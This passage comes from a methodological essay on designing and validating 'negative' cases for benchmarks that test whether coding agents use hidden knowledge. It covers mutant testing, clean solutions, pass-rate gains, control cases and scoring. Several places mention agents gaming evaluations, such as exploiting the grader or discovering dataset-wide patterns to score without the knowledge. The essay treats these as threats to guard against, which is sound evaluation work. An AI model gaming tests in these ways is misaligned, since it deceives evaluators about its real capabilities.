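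Partial credit can also be misleading. Suppose 2 of a case's 12 checks depend on the rule, and the score is the share of checks passed. A clean solution then scores 0.83, which a reader might mistake for partial knowledge of the rule. Grading the rule separately, as in the baseline runs, avoids this.

### Testing the tests with wrong variants

Another way to check hidden tests is to run them on *mutants*, which are copies of a correct solution with a deliberate fault added. Good tests should reject them.

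In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, a language model writes up to five mutants for each task, each of which violates one clause of the task statement. Before a set of tests is accepted, it has to meet three conditions:

- The reference solution passes in three fresh runs, which helps to catch tests with unstable results.
- The unchanged project fails at least one test of the requested work.
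- Every mutant fails a test for the clause that it violates.

The first workable sets of tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants, or 20.7%. In one task, a server had to admit everybody if its list of permitted addresses was empty. If the list contained only address ranges, the server had to block addresses outside them. The mutant admitted everybody in both cases. The tests missed it because every list they used contained both single addresses and ranges. The invoice test without a credit note has the same kind of gap, since none of its inputs exposes the fault.

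The model that writes the tests never receives the mutants. When a mutant passes the tests, the model receives only a description of which clause the mutant violated, what input triggers the fault and what goes wrong. With access to the mutant, it might write a test that catches that mutant but misses other versions of the same fault.

Unlike a clean solution, each of these mutants breaks a stated requirement. If the tests reject every mutant, they are strict in the right places, but they may be too strict elsewhere. To check for this, the developers add a blind solver, an agent that attempts the task without seeing the reference solution or the tests. The model that wrote the tests judges whether the agent's work is correct and revises the tests if their results differ from its judgment.

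A comparison on 30 tasks whose tests changed in this process shows how common the problem can be. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, judged which submissions by two weaker models were correct:

| Solver and version of the tests | Correct submissions rejected | Incorrect submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, first version | 34 of 50 | 3 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, revised version | 17 of 50 | 9 of 37 |
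| GPT-5.5, first version | 38 of 47 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5, revised version | 23 of 47 | 12 of 40 |

These tasks are not typical, because their tests needed changing, and a model's judgement of correctness can be wrong. But even the revised tests rejected a third to a half of the correct work. With tests like these, an uninformed solver could fail most of its runs for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge.

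The blind solver is similar to the writer of a clean solution, but there is only one per task, and its judge has seen the reference solution. Several clean solutions and a reviewer who hasn't seen the reference would make the check stronger, but would also add work. Writing and refining the tests for these 30 tasks already took 6.4 times as many tokens as writing them once without checks.

The nearest published match to the four versions in the table of expected results comes from Che, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *GameLogicBench*, a benchmark in which agents program the rules of computer games. Each task has four kinds of solution:

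- A proper solution must pass with some margin to spare.
- A second solution, built differently but with the same behaviour, must also pass.
- A naive solution with common logic errors must fail.
- Mutants that each lack one required capability must fail in a scenario designed to expose that gap.

Of about 200 ideas, 122 survived construction, these checks and a review by another agent. People then admitted 72. When Che and colleagues built the tests without checking them against mutants, some incorrect submissions passed.

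The naive solution fails through ordinary errors, so it is not a clean solution. A mutant that lacks only the hidden rule is closer to one, and in the invoice case it would return the same 1,000 and 460 as a clean solution. But the mutant starts as a copy of the correct solution and keeps its function names, formats and structure. If the tests wrongly require one of those names, the mutant meets that requirement, while an independently written clean solution fails. In GameLogicBench, one agent writes the tests and all these solutions, so they may share unstated assumptions.

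Mutants are still useful in a knowledge benchmark for checking how precisely the tests capture the rule. The credit note of 2 March doesn't pin down the exact limit, just as the one of 2 April didn't. Each document below, added to the example separately, exposes a different misunderstanding:

| Wrong version of the rule | Added document | Correct totals | Totals from the wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
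| The limit is two days | Credit note for 20, dated 3 March | 940 and 500 | 960 and 480 |
| The limit is five days | Credit note for 10, dated 4 March | 960 and 490 | 950 and 500 |
| The rule covers invoices too | Invoice for 100, dated 3 March | 960 and 600 | 1,060 and 500 |

If the original March invoices all date from after the fifth, every one of these wrong versions passes the original test.

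Weak tests of this kind are common even in well-known benchmarks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 agent submissions that had passed the original tests.

### Tests that demand a procedure

A test can also reject correct work because the solver did not follow a prescribed procedure. Wang and colleagues found two tasks with such tests among the 83 in SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skill documents with its tasks, and excluded both from their experiments.

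In a travel-planning task, the test searches the record of the agent's actions for calls to particular functions that come with the skill. An agent that meets 10 of the 11 requirements without those functions scores zero. In the other task, the agent counts coins in a video of a computer game. The reference answer comes from frames that the video file stores at certain points, and the test requires exactly that number. An agent that samples the video once per second and counts correctly still fails.

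Baseline runs of the travel-planning task wouldn't show whether anybody needs the skill's advice to plan a good trip. Solvers without the skill don't have the functions, so their pass rate is zero, and those with the skill can pass by calling them. The task would therefore look like an excellent negative whether or not the advice is needed.

In the clean-solution test, a solution that produces a good itinerary without calling the expected functions fails the check on function calls. It still fails after the designer adds whatever the skill teaches about planning trips. Passing depends on having the functions, so the designer should replace this check with checks on the itinerary, such as its dates and budget.

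Some hidden knowledge is a procedure. A firm may require programmers to change its database only through a certain script because the script also writes an audit log. It is fair to test for use of the script if the designer has declared it as the hidden rule and it is stated in the artefact. If the procedure leaves a visible result, such as an entry in the audit log, it is better to test for that result, so that solutions that meet the firm's requirement another way can also pass.

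The coin-counting task could become a legitimate case in the same way. Its designer would have to declare the choice of frames as the hidden rule and make sure the instruction doesn't simply ask for the number of coins. Wang and colleagues had good reason to exclude it, since they wanted to know whether a model could still do the work without the document. The two exclusions hardly affected their average results, changing no main estimate by more than 0.02 percentage points, but they would matter much more in a benchmark where people interpret each failure separately.

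### Who decides that a solution is idiomatic

The clean-solution test depends on somebody's judgement that a solution follows ordinary good practice, and there is no agreed standard for that judgement. Trivedi and Schmitt acknowledge that clean code has no precise definition and measure it by counting the warnings from SonarQube, a program that looks for untidy or risky code. Such a tool can reject a messy solution, but it would rate the function that returns 1,000 and 460 nearly the same as the one that returns 960 and 500. For a negative case, the important question is whether a competent person would choose that behaviour.

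A model's judgment from the text about whether a criterion requires hidden knowledge is only approximate. Wang and colleagues had a model select the grading criteria that a competent engineer couldn't reliably meet without information from the skill, and compared its choices with their own labels for 120 criteria. About 85% of its selections were right, and it found 81% of the criteria it should have selected. In one mistake, it selected a criterion against using `any`, a catch-all type in TypeScript. The skill document states this rule, but good programmers routinely avoid `any`, and the model under test always did so unaided. After selection and a further check on the tasks, 6,802 criteria remained, and four models met 10.0% of them in every run without the skill.

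People can also disagree about whether a solution is correct, as an example from Yu and colleagues suggests. The task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original tests used only a text password, and 25 submissions without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues count those submissions as wrong because a programmer can look up the method's restriction. Another reviewer might accept them, arguing that passwords are normally text. If a writer of clean solutions left out the conversion, a stricter test would fail that solution for a reason unrelated to any hidden rule.

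The designer can reduce such disputes by asking two or three experienced reviewers who don't know the rule whether each solution meets everything in the instruction and whether they would accept it from a colleague. The designer should settle the list of accepted solutions before running the hidden tests. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to save a weak case by deciding afterwards that a solution that passed wasn't idiomatic.

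Reviewers may disagree about the best solution. Many of Tian and colleagues' cases involve a choice between defensible definitions. In one, the hidden convention is to divide by 235, where a reasonable solver might divide by 240. In the invoice case, a reviewer may prefer to count a credit note in the month of its own date or in the month of the invoice it corrects. If both versions fail the rule checks and pass after a small edit, the designer doesn't need to decide which is more idiomatic.

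## Confirming that the knowledge makes the case solvable

A clean solution to the invoice case passes the hidden tests once the designer adds the three-day rule, but the designer already knew what the rule meant and where it belonged in the code. A solver that has only the knowledge artefact must notice that the rule applies, interpret it correctly and build it into its own program. If no solver manages this, the case is useless, even if solvers reliably fail it without the artefact.

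Models often still fail a task after being given the knowledge it seemed to require. Tian and colleagues reanalysed published results from the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of conversational agents, where models attempted 114 tasks four times each with and without a manual of procedures. With the manual, GPT-4.1 solved only 53% of the tasks it had never solved without it, and o4-mini solved 57%. The remaining tasks, nearly half for each model, therefore had some other obstacle, or the manual didn't explain the procedure well enough.

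### The gain in pass rate

The gain, *p*₁ − *p*₀, is the pass rate with the knowledge minus the pass rate without it. A similar index in educational testing, associated with Cox and Vargas (1966), compares the share of students who answer an item correctly after instruction with the share who did so before. Students may also change in other ways between the two tests, for instance by remembering the questions. An agent can start fresh in both conditions, so the gain is less likely to reflect such changes.

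Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a logarithmic scale. They train one copy of a model on inputs and their labels, and another on the labels with a blank input. For an example *x* with the correct label *y*, they define the pointwise V-information as

PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*),

where *g*′[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the first copy gives to the correct label, and *g*[∅](*y*) is the probability that the second copy gives to it. A value of 1 bit means that the input doubles the probability.

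The counterpart for an artefact would be log₂(*p*₁/*p*₀), but this is a poor criterion for admitting cases. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 and a rise from 0.1 to 1 both count as 3.3 bits, although after the first rise the solver still fails nine times in ten with the artefact. The designer also wants *p*₀ to be zero, and the ratio then has no finite value.

Negative values are more useful. They mean that a model would have done better without the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a dataset of grammatical judgements were mislabelled. If solvers do worse on a case with the artefact than without it, the designer should check the expected answer as well as the artefact.

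### Fifteen tasks with and without a specification

Tian and colleagues ran their fifteen tasks between late June and late August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task in the Claude Code harness five times with the artefact and five times without it. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus attempted each task five times in a different harness, OpenCode, always with the artefact.

Opus passed 51 of 75 runs (68.0%) with the artefact and none of 75 without it. Qwen passed 17 of 75 (22.7%). Tian and colleagues kept a task only if it met three conditions:

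- Opus passed at least three of five runs with the artefact.
- Opus passed no run without it.
- Qwen passed at most two of five runs with it.

| Number of tasks | Opus without artefact | Opus with artefact | Qwen with artefact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 to 2 of 5 | Keep |
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Keep |
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Keep |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Reject |
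| 2 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 or 1 of 5 | Reject |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Reject |

All fifteen tasks passed the test that withholds the knowledge, including the three in the last row, which neither model ever solved even with it. On the uninformed runs alone, those three are indistinguishable from the five best tasks. Tian and colleagues have programs that compute the correct answers, so the three tasks have solutions, but no agent has reached one from the artefact.

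Tian and colleagues set the condition on Qwen because they want tasks that might be useful for training models, so they reject those that a second configuration already passes easily. For a knowledge benchmark, this condition removes good cases. Opus always passed the three tasks in the fourth row with the artefact and never without it. Qwen passed them three times in five, which suggests that they require little skill beyond applying the rules. A designer of negatives could drop this condition and keep ten tasks instead of seven.

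Five runs with the artefact and five without are a small sample for deciding about a single task. Opus passed one kept task three times with the artefact and never without it. If the artefact made no difference and three of the ten runs passed by luck, all three would be runs with the artefact one time in twelve. For a task passed in all five runs with the artefact and none without it, the same calculation gives one in 252.

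The pooled result is much firmer. With no passes in 75 runs, the average uninformed pass rate across the fifteen tasks is probably below 4%, though individual tasks could be well above that. The lack of passes also partly makes up for the incomplete leak audits. Any leaks in the six tasks without an audit script didn't help Opus pass in 30 runs, though they might help a stronger solver. Outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison because Tian and colleagues have released only five of the tasks.

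### How reliably an informed solver should pass

A task that Opus solves in 60% of informed runs (*p*₁ = 0.6) meets the condition set by Tian and colleagues, but failures on it would be hard to interpret in a benchmark. Suppose an agent retrieves the necessary rule from memory in half of its runs and never passes without it. If *p*₁ is 0.6, the agent fails 70% of the time, and it had retrieved the rule in 29% of those failures. If *p*₁ is 0.95, it fails 52.5% of the time, and it had retrieved the rule in only 5% of those failures.

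Requiring three passes in five doesn't reliably exclude weak cases. A stricter requirement of nine passes in ten does much better:

| True pass rate with the artefact | Chance of at least 3 passes in 5 | Chance of at least 9 passes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 74% |
| 0.95 | Over 99% | 91% |

The stricter requirement also rejects about a quarter of the cases with a true rate of 0.9. This is usually acceptable, since the designer runs the informed condition only on cases that have passed the earlier tests and can stop after a second failure. Before dropping a case, the designer should read the failed runs. For example, if several solvers move January's credit notes into December of the wrong year, an invoice list without January dates would avoid the problem and test the rule equally well.

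### What the document contributes

A higher pass rate with the artefact doesn't prove that the rule caused the improvement. The artefact might also help by reminding the agent to work carefully or by providing useful code. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without skill documents in the *SkillsBench* benchmark. They acknowledge that some of the gain could come from having more text in the prompt, and they suggest comparing each document with random or irrelevant text of the same length.

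Tian and colleagues ran this kind of control on the product-cost task. They kept the artefact's structure and nearly its exact length but changed three values. Overhead went from 12% to 15%, the value for a missing price from 0.00 to the average of related prices, and the value for a circular reference from −1.00 to 0.00. Opus passed none of five runs with this version and all five with the correct one. Neither a plausible document on the right subject nor the parts that both versions shared were therefore enough to pass.

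The control covers one task and one model, and Tian and colleagues report only the pass rate, which doesn't show why runs failed. A part that costs 100 and passes through two levels of assembly should come to 125.44 at the original 12% overhead and 132.25 at the altered 15%. If the failed runs returned 132.25, Opus read the altered document and followed it. If they returned something else, the alteration may have confused it. A designer can check this by writing a second reference solution for the altered rules and comparing the failed runs with it.

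Tian and colleagues also tested how much of the artefact a solver needs. For a task about indexing publications, they cut it from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 by removing explanations and worked examples. This left a rule about what to include, an order of precedence, two tables of alternative names and one calculation convention. Opus passed all five runs with either version. A short artefact is preferable for an admission test because it contains less that could help the solver besides the hidden knowledge.

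The comparison is much harder to interpret when more than the document changes. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) tested Brief, their own company's product, which retrieves a software team's past decisions for a coding agent. Compliance with those decisions rose from 46% to 95%. But the agent with Brief also had 30 minutes instead of five, wrote a specification with acceptance criteria before it started, and could ask for guidance while coding. They acknowledge that the different workflow probably contributed to the improvement. To find out how much, they could give the baseline agent the same workflow and time limit without the recorded decisions.

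### Failing a case despite knowing the rule

Qwen never solved the product-cost task in OpenCode, although it had the artefact each time. It also failed all five runs of a task about scoring the risk of contract clauses. It might have misunderstood the rules, been unable to do the calculations, or had trouble working in the harness.

Tian and colleagues separated these explanations with what they call a *recitation probe*. They put the artefact into an ordinary conversation, without tools or files, and asked Qwen to restate the private rules, four for the product-cost task and six for the contract task. They then gave it the instruction and the data in the same conversation and asked for the final answer. In all 20 conversations, ten per task, Qwen restated every rule correctly and gave the right answer.

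Qwen could therefore understand the rules and do the calculations. Its failures in OpenCode more likely came from finding files, using tools or writing the output in the required format. The probe can't show which, and it also made the work easier in other ways. Restating the rules may have helped Qwen apply them, and the contract task used only five of the contracts. A designer could locate the problem by putting the difficulties back one at a time, starting with a conversation in which Qwen doesn't restate the rules and then moving the data into files.

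If Qwen in OpenCode had been the only solver tested, the product-cost case would have had a pass rate of zero in both conditions, and the designer would have dropped it as unsolvable. But Opus in Claude Code solved it every time. These results don't show that Opus is the better model, because the harness changed along with the model.

The probe is also useful after a case has entered a benchmark. An agent built on Qwen and OpenCode fails this case even when it is given the rules, so its failure in a memory test isn't evidence that it forgot them. Anyone who evaluates a new system should therefore exclude the cases that the system can't solve even with the artefact.

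### Artefacts that contain the answer

Suppose the hidden test for the invoice case used only the original three documents, and the artefact listed the March total as 800 and the April total as 900. Solvers would fail without the artefact and pass with it, so the gain would be close to 1. But the case would test only whether an agent can copy two numbers, and no one could tell this from the pass rates.

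Li and colleagues explicitly forbid such artefacts. A skill has to help with a whole class of tasks. It must not contain file names, paths or identifiers from the task, values from its specification, an exact series of commands that solves it, references to particular tests, or expected outputs. An automatic agent checks every submission for these, and people review those that pass. Contributors also have to write skills independently of the benchmark, from public sources or earlier experience, and the instructions may not tell the agent which skill to use. The reviews also covered many other requirements, and 87 of the 400 submitted tasks passed them all.

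The rules also ban task-specific constants and "magic numbers", meaning unexplained values in code. A designer of negatives can't apply this ban literally, because the three in the three-day rule is such a number. What matters is whether the number belongs to the rule or to one set of data:

| Statement in the artefact | Acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit notes dated on the first three calendar days of a month count towards the previous month | Yes | It applies to any list of invoices |
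| For example, a credit note for 50 dated 1 September reduces the August total | Yes, if no test uses this document | It explains the rule with other data |
| Move the credit note of 2 April to March | No | It applies the rule to the test data for the solver |
| Write each month as "2026-03" | Only if the instruction also states it | It supplies a requirement unrelated to the rule |

The problem in the last row is easy to miss. Li and colleagues found that, in the ten tasks with the largest gains, helpful skills often contained ready-made scripts and details of the file format that the tests expected. Skills can legitimately help an agent this way, but in a negative case the gain could then reflect knowledge of the format instead of the rule.

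Testing the unchanged artefact with a second set of data can show whether it states a rule or contains the answer. A rule should work equally well for both sets, while the answer to the first will be useless for the second. Tasks in which the solver submits a program partly do this already, since the hidden tests can run the program on several inputs. The risk that the artefact gives away the answer is greater where the solver submits only a finished report or a table of figures.

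With planted rules, the designer usually writes the task and the artefact together, so the artefact can't be independent in the way Li and colleagues require. A second person can reduce this problem by writing the artefact from a statement of the rule, without seeing the test data.

### When knowledge only helps

Most benchmarks that compare performance with and without the knowledge don't require it to be necessary. Li and colleagues, for example, write their instructions so that a knowledgeable person could do the task without the skill. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents on 91 repairs to scientific software with and without explanatory material such as equations, excerpts from papers and expert guidance. Both conditions included any definitions needed to make a task well posed.

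| Comparison | Pass rate without the knowledge | Pass rate with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 68.0% |
| Li and colleagues, average of 18 pairs of model and harness | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| τ²-bench telecom, GPT-4.1 | 34.2% | 51.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-flash | 16.5% | 23.1% |

The tasks, models and harnesses differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. The column without the knowledge is more informative because it shows that agents often succeed without it in every comparison except the one by Tian and colleagues. A pass in those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the supplied material.

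The decline for GPT-5.6-sol may be due to chance. It solved 12 tasks only without the material and 8 only with it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if the material made no difference. But after reading the runs, Xu and colleagues suggest that the material sometimes led the agent to accept a supplied explanation too early. Li and colleagues also found worse average results with the skill on 13 of their 87 tasks, sometimes because it prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method where the agent's usual approach worked better.

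Documents can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its score. Many software projects keep instructions for coding agents in a file such as AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without such files. The agents generally followed the instructions in the developer-written files, but these files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21).

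This isn't surprising, because Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents detailed task descriptions and aimed for tests that accept any implementation meeting the description, so an agent could ignore the project's conventions and still pass. To turn one of these conventions into a negative case, a designer would have to add a test that depends on it.

Some tasks in a benchmark can be suitable even if the average gain is low. In Li and colleagues' data, agents never solved a task about detecting network intrusions without the skill, but solved it in 81.5% of runs with it. The pass rate on another task rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. A designer could look for candidates among such tasks, but would still have to check whether the skill supplied a rule that no outsider could derive or only a useful script.

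### Telling a solver's failure from a task's defect

When informed solvers keep failing, the designer has to find out whether the solvers or the case is at fault. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a well-known benchmark of coding agents. They reviewed all 731 public tasks and changed or removed 480 (66%), repairing 391 individually and discarding 89.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect of the same defect on a negative case |
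|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 | Correct solutions can fail in both conditions |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Informed solvers fail too, unless the artefact states the requirement |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Solvers that follow the instruction fail in both conditions |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Uninformed solvers can pass |
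| Tests miss part of the work | 1 | 33 | Incomplete solutions can pass, possibly in both conditions |
| Other | 15 | 6 | No confirmed defect in most of these tasks |

The 66% probably overstates how many tasks had given wrong results. Fifteen of the repairs were rewordings that fixed no defect, and in 223 tasks the only individual change was to the grading files, for example to stop them from running a whole project's tests when only one part mattered. But the first three rows contain 403 tasks with defects that can make correct work fail.

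The review used two kinds of audit. In the first, a language model read each task's instruction, tests and reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and harness attempted every task, and a language model read the record of each failed run, the submitted code and the tests. It attributed the failure to the task if the tests had rejected code that fitted a reasonable reading of the instruction. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

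In Dan and colleagues' study, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking these flags against specific lines of the files, and they rejected the flags on 45 tasks. If a hidden test checked behaviour that the instruction left out, they added the behaviour to the instruction without describing how the reference solution implements it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then worked from the new instruction alone. Dan and colleagues accepted the repair only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

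One repaired task is to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the program has to use the name of its folder instead. Agents returned "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The reference solution removes ".app", so it passed. Every agent failed because the instruction didn't mention this step. After Dan and colleagues added it to the instruction, all five systems they tested passed.

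This task also looked like a perfect negative case in its pass rates, because every solver failed without the sentence about the ending and passed with it. Nobody had meant to hide the requirement, but a paired comparison can't show whether an omission was deliberate, so a designer of negative cases has to declare the hidden rule before running one. Otherwise, the designer could add any forgotten requirement to the artefact afterwards and claim that the case was built to test knowledge of it.

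The same audit works on a negative case if the auditor also receives the artefact. For each failed informed run, the auditor checks whether the solution fits a reasonable reading of the instruction and the artefact together. Suppose the artefact for the invoice case specifies only "the first three days of a month", and a solver takes this to mean working days. In March 2026, which began on a Sunday, that solver would also move a credit note dated 4 March back to February. That reading is reasonable, so the artefact should be corrected to "calendar days". If a solver reads "calendar days" and still moves the credit note of 4 March, the solver has made a mistake.

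After revising the artefact, the designer should repeat the informed runs and ask a new person to write a solution from the revised version. The uninformed runs remain valid if only the artefact has changed, because those solvers never received it.

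## Shortcuts that the tests do not detect

A case can pass all the earlier admission tests and still have a shortcut, because those tests cover only some of the ways a solver might reach the answer. If uninformed solvers often pass the invoice case, there must be a way to get the firm's totals without the three-day rule. Such a way may exist even if they all fail, because these solvers may simply not have found it.

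Other solvers may not use a shortcut that one solver finds. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge where an agent's run went wrong, makes this point about clues in the record of the run. The study tests whether a judge relies on a clue by moving the clue and leaving the agent's error in place, so a change in the judge's answer must come from the clue. If a file name seems to hint at the rule, a designer could similarly rename the file and run the solver again. This test helps to interpret published scores, but a designer who is still building the benchmark can simply repair the case, whether or not any solver uses the shortcut.

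### Shortcuts that need the document

The early baselines for natural language inference read only the hypothesis and ignored the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with a shortcut that no such baseline can find. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the combination gives the label:

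| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| **C in the premise** | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
| **E in the premise** | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Every code word appears once with each label, so a single code word doesn't help predict the label. In the most extreme version, the examples consist only of these nine combinations. A model that reads only one half of each example can then do no better than chance, but a model that reads both halves can label every example correctly without understanding any of the sentences.

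Feng and colleagues found a milder pattern of this kind in a real dataset. Their classifier labelled 70.1% of the examples correctly from the hypothesis alone. When it also saw the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6%, which cut its errors by about 15%. With only the noun "camera" from the premise, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. In similar training examples, children were smiling at a camera. Some of the gain may come from sensible inference, since the noun is a real part of the premise, but a correct label based on one noun doesn't show that a model understood the whole sentence.

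In a knowledge benchmark, the uninformed solver sees only part of the input, because it doesn't get the artefact. Its failures therefore can't rule out a shortcut that needs both the artefact and the files. Suppose the project folder contains twenty numbered settings profiles for the firm's accounting program, and profile 17 applies the rule about credit notes. The artefact is headed "Month-end guide (profile 17)". An uninformed solver has no reason to choose that profile, but an informed solver can load it and get the right totals after reading only the heading.

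The designer can check for this shortcut by deleting only the statement of the rule from the artefact. If solvers still pass, something other than the rule is helping them. The wrong-values control used by Tian and colleagues would also expose it, because a solver that loads profile 17 passes regardless of what is written in the artefact about credit notes.

Irrelevant text alone seems unlikely to create such a shortcut. *SkillCenter* (2026), a paper about a large library of skill documents, describes 260 small tasks that depend on arbitrary conventions, such as custom checksums. Agents given documents found by keyword search scored 0%, because none of the documents contained the conventions. The designer should therefore worry mainly about material in the artefact that relates to the task.

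The most likely source of such a shortcut is a worked example. Suppose the artefact explains that a credit note for 50 dated 1 September reduces the August total. A solver might copy the example and move every credit note back a month, ignoring the three-day limit. The only credit note in the original invoice case is dated 2 April, which is within the limit, so this solver returns the firm's totals and passes.

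The designer can test whether a model passes only by copying a worked example by removing the example and repeating the informed runs. In the publication task, Opus still passed every run after Tian and colleagues cut the worked examples, so it didn't need to copy them.

A solver can also pass by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. This is one reason Dong and colleagues never let the agent see reference solutions, expected values or the code that checks its work.

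### Patterns across cases

Some shortcuts are patterns that appear only in the dataset as a whole. Feng and colleagues point out that people who inspect examples one at a time can't see them.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases, and in each the solver must decide whether a credit note counts in the month of its date or in the month before. By default, it counts in the month of its date. The designer includes only cases where the default is wrong, as the definition of a negative requires. A solver that always answers "the month before" then scores 100% without knowing any of the rules.

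Each case is sound on its own, since uninformed solvers choose the default and fail, while informed solvers pass. The flaw is in the selection of cases. The default is wrong in all of them, so a solver can pass by always reversing it. If the designer adds 100 control cases where the default is correct, that solver's score falls to 50%.

Let *c* be the share of control cases. A solver that always reverses the default scores 1 − *c*, and one that always follows it scores *c*. The higher of these two scores is lowest when *c* is one half, so an even split is safest if the benchmark reports a single average.

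A solver could discover the pattern if its developers adjust its instructions until the benchmark score rises, or if it keeps notes on earlier cases. Later models may also learn it in training from the benchmark's documentation, which may say that the obvious answer is always wrong.

The danger is greatest when a case has only two possible answers, because ruling out the default leaves one. In the original invoice case, a solver that knows only that the default is wrong must still choose between moving the credit note back a month, moving it to the month of the invoice it corrects, and ignoring it. But if the hidden rules all moved amounts to an earlier period, the solver would have fewer answers to guess between.

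Benchmarks made from recorded failures can have such patterns too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines datasets in which a model must find the step where an agent's run went wrong. In τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational agents, only 11.1% of failures have a decisive step that replaying the run can verify, and the rest are labelled by convention. In datasets where few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. Harvested negatives could have a similar problem if, for example, one strict reviewer rejected all the original changes for the same reason.

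Huang and colleagues mix rules that agree with agents' habits and rules that oppose them, so an agent cannot pass by following its defaults alone. But an agent that always did the unusual thing could do well on the opposing rules, which they score separately. Publishing the score for the agreeing rules as well would expose such an agent.

### Building control cases

A control should differ from its negative only in the detail that decides whether the rule applies. If all the negatives have long instructions and the controls have short ones, a solver can tell them apart by length.

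| Case | Document | Correct month | What the case would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Credit note dated 2 April | March | A solver that always uses the default |
| Control | Credit note dated 15 April | April | A solver that moves every credit note |
| Control | Credit note dated 4 April | April | A solver that has only a vague idea of the limit |
| Control | Invoice dated 2 April | April | A solver that moves every early document |

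If a case asks for a program, the hidden tests can run it on all these documents, so a program that reverses the default everywhere fails within a single case. Separate controls matter more when the solver makes only one decision per case, such as whether to ask for confirmation before sending a payment.

Controls can also have faults. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) pairs each question that has a tempting wrong answer with a control version in which that answer is right. In one type of question, a process takes *t* hours, and the correct answer is *t* − 1, although *t*/2 is tempting. The control adds that the process progresses at a constant rate, which makes *t*/2 correct.

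The first run scored only 88% on the controls, and some of them were ambiguous. In a question about people sewing jackets, the intended answer was 4 hours, but 7 hours was also right if each person made a whole jacket. Both the control and the version with the tempting answer now include a sentence saying that the people share the work evenly. Because the sentence is in both versions, it can't be used to distinguish them.

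Control cases therefore need admission tests too, with different expected results. Solvers should pass a control both with and without the artefact, and a clean idiomatic solution should pass every check. If solvers fail without the artefact, the task may be broken, or its default may not be what the designer thinks. If they fail only with the artefact, it may make the rule sound broader than it is.

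### Scoring negatives and controls together

Let *a* be the share of negatives that a solver passes and *b* the share of controls. A useful score is

*s* = *a* + *b* − 1.

If a solver has no knowledge of the rules and reverses the default with probability *r*, it passes a share *r* of the negatives and 1 − *r* of the controls, so it scores 0 for any *r*. A solver that applies every rule correctly scores 1.

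The score also works for partial knowledge. Suppose a solver knows the rules for a share *k* of the cases, always applies them correctly, and otherwise reverses the default with probability *r*. For cases with two options, this gives

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*

*b* = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *r*)

and hence *s* = *k*. The solver's guessing strategy cancels out.

| Solver | Negatives passed | Controls passed | *s* |
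|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the default | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always reverses the default | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Knows half of the rules and otherwise follows the default | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Knows half of the rules and otherwise reverses the default | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Knows all the rules | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The two solvers that know half of the rules score very differently on the negatives, although their knowledge is the same. A benchmark without controls would rank one far above the other.

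The designer can also count a negative and its control as a single item and give credit only if the solver passes both. This is easier to explain and gives no credit to a solver that always follows or always reverses the default, though a solver that guesses at random still gets a quarter of the pairs right. Whichever score the designer chooses, they should also publish *a* and *b*, because a solver that applies a rule too widely needs a different remedy from one that fails to apply it.

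### Training a predictor on the benchmark

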